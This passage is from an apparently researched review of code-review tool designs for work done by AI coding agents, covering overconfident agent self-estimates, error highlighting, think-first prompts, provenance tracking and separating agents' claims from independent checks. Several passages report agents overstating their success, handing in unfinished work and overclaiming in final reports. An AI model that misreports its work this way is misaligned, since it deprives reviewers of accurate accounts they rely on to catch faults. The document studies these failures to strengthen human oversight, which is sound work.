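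Improbable tokens are a poor guide to errors because a model can assign a low probability to correct code that could have been written another way. In this study, the marked tokens included `def`, the keyword that begins a Python function, while some obvious errors went unmarked. A model might also assign a very high probability to `[:-1]` where it is wrong, because it is so common in Python.

The better highlights depended on six people having already corrected the same code, which no team could arrange for every change. A practical tool would have to predict the edits, and its predictions would be less accurate. Even the ideal highlights could be incomplete. In one task, removing the only highlighted character made the code pass every test, but it still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight missed this case, as did five of the 21 who didn't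 see it, so the highlight may not have been the cause.

### Can agents predict their own success?

A review tool could display one confidence figure for an agent's whole job, such as "82% likely to be correct". The evidence that such figures can help comes from simpler tasks. In the beer-review experiment, people who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. The researchers had first adjusted the AI's confidence to match its real accuracy. No group saw the answers without the confidence, so the improvement may not have come from showing the confidence.

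Coding agents' own estimates are much less accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each patch without running tests and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
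|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before the work began, Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99%. If a missed fault takes eight hours to repair, a developer who believed that figure would expect skipping an hour-long check to add about five minutes of repair time per task. The true expected repair time would be more than six hours.

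Newer models are also overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra long engineering tasks, providing some test cases and hiding others. The models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points. *AgentTime* (2026) found an average overestimate of 20 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On one project, two models recognized that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at around 70%, when they had scored 7% and 14.5%.

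These results may make agents look more overconfident than they are in everyday work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that the best agents already did well, and the agents failed most of the tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. An agent that always predicts a 75% chance of success will seem overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

Project size may also matter. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared models' confidence that their code was secure with the results of security tests. The mismatch was three to four times as large for code in a repository as for isolated functions. The researchers counted any patch that failed to build as insecure, which accounts for part of the increase.

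A team could use its own log of past results to correct an agent's estimates of its chance of success. If the agent's estimate is 73% but it succeeds 35% of the time, the tool can display 35%. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction of this kind removed nearly all of GPT's average error. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that a single correction is too coarse for code revisions and proposes accounting for each edit's local context.

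However, the estimates also have to be higher for good patches than for bad ones. A tool that displays 35% beside every patch is little more useful than the developer who predicted 60% for both renames and session changes. Given one good patch and one bad one, GPT rated the good one higher 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. The share of bad patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct, while the reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave it 25%. But GPT became equally doubtful about good and bad patches, and Claude's and Gemini's improvement in telling them apart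 could be due to chance.

Some models can learn from their failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of the tasks. Several, including Claude Sonnet models, began to decline more contracts and earned more money, though every model remained overconfident. On longer repository tasks, the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. If a model's estimate of its chance of success rises late in a task, that may therefore be no reason to review its work less carefully.

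### Making people think first

A tool can be designed to make people think before they see an AI's answer, to discourage them from accepting it uncritically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some saw the suggestion and an explanation right away, and others had no AI.

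| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance, but they still did worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. The three methods used did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer over the other two.

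The overall results barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions and, judging by the averages, accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, if all mistakes were equally serious, making people think first would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. In software, missing a fault usually does far more harm than sending back a good change, so the method could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable agent.

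People rated the tools that made them think first as more complex, though they did not find the task harder. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only the half of participants who most enjoy demanding thought clearly improved, and they liked and trusted those tools less. The session lasted only about 15 minutes. Over months of work, people might learn to enter a careless first answer, much as they learn to click through permission prompts.

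In code review, the closest equivalent would be for the reviewer, before opening the agent's changes, to write down two or three cases that could go wrong. For the password task, one might be "the owner logged in on the laptop first". This would supply the test case that the live display needs, but nobody seems to have tested the practice with agents.

### Showing where code came from

A tool can also show which code an AI wrote and the instruction that prompted it. In *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers, who disagreed about how useful this would be to a reviewer. One said it would help to decide "which sections to look at more", while another did not care where code came from if it worked and looked good.

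The researchers then built EvoGraph, an editor extension that records prompts and code changes as a branching history, so a developer can trace a change back to the prompt that produced it. Twenty participants did one task with EvoGraph and one with an ordinary AI interface. They reported that EvoGraph made the AI's changes easier to track and took less mental effort. These self-reports don't measure whether developers catch more faults with EvoGraph.

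A plain "AI-generated" label probably reduces overtrust less. Exarhakos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such transparency can help developers validate and repair code, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the label had no significant effect on whether reviewers accepted wrong revisions. The label also becomes less informative as agents write more of the code. Reviewers can use it to decide where to start if an agent wrote ten files out of 100, but if the agent wrote 95, the label rules out only five, and reviewers will probably stop noticing it.

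Reviewers can learn from the instruction behind a change however much code agents write. A reviewer who sees "end every session except the one where the password changed" beside `return sessions[:-1]` can ask why the code doesn't check which session that was.

### Separating claims from checks

An agent's summary usually mixes things that someone could verify with things that the agent merely asserts. A review page could list them separately, as in this invented example for the password task:

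| The agent's claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | The build system ran three tests on this version, and all passed | Checked |
| Only the current session stays open | No test puts the current session before another one | Not checked |
| Tried on two devices | No record of a trial | Not checked |

The first row alone might make a reviewer more confident, since silent faults are dangerous because they pass the checks. The other two rows show what nobody has examined. The tool needs independent records to fill in those rows, and something other than the agent has to notice the missing test case.

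Jarmak describes a system in which an agent can mark a job as ready for checking, but the job counts as complete only with independent evidence. Each result records the versions of the code and the check that produced it, so a pass from before the agent's last edit does not count. Agents often hand in unfinished work. In one test Jarmak cites, a model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to evaluate agents, giving them files to review and checking their final reports against records of what they did.

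For large changes, a tool could also direct reviewers to the riskiest parts. In a pull request that changes forty files, it might begin with the few that affect passwords, sessions or live data. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose a review process that carries information from one stage to the next:

1. The author creates the pull request and records why the change is needed.
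2. AI tools add information that reviewers will need.
3. The system helps to choose suitable reviewers.
4. People review the change with help from AI agents.
5. The team keeps what it learned for later reviews.

Kamalı and colleagues propose this as a vision for future research, in which people keep the important decisions throughout, but they have not tested it. They list automation bias among the open problems. A page that puts the risky files first could make that bias worse by leading reviewers to skim the rest. Reviewers in the trial by Tufano and colleagues did the same when they started from an AI's comments.

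| Design | Failure it addresses | Who took part in the test | Tested with agents that edit repositories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that exposes the error | Checking takes too much effort | 731 members of the public, solving mazes | No |
| Comments explaining assertions | Reviewers misunderstand the check | 86 Python programmers | No, short functions |
| Live display of values | Reviewers do not see what the code does | 17 participants | No, short suggestions |
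| Highlighting likely edits | Reviewers look in the wrong place | 30 employees of a technology company | No, short pieces of code |
| Agent's estimate of its success | Reviewers do not know which changes to check | No reviewers, only AI models | Yes, but only for the accuracy of the estimates |
| Making people think first | People accept answers without thinking | 199 members of the public, judging meals | No |
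| History linking code to prompts | Reviewers do not know why the code changed | 20 participants, reporting their impressions | With an AI assistant in a code editor |
| Visible failed check | Reviewers miss faults that look fine | 36 participants | With a coding agent, on set Python tasks |
| Separate lists of claims and checks | Reviewers take the agent's word | Apparently nobody | No |
| Staged review with human decisions | Reviewers lack context | Nobody | No |
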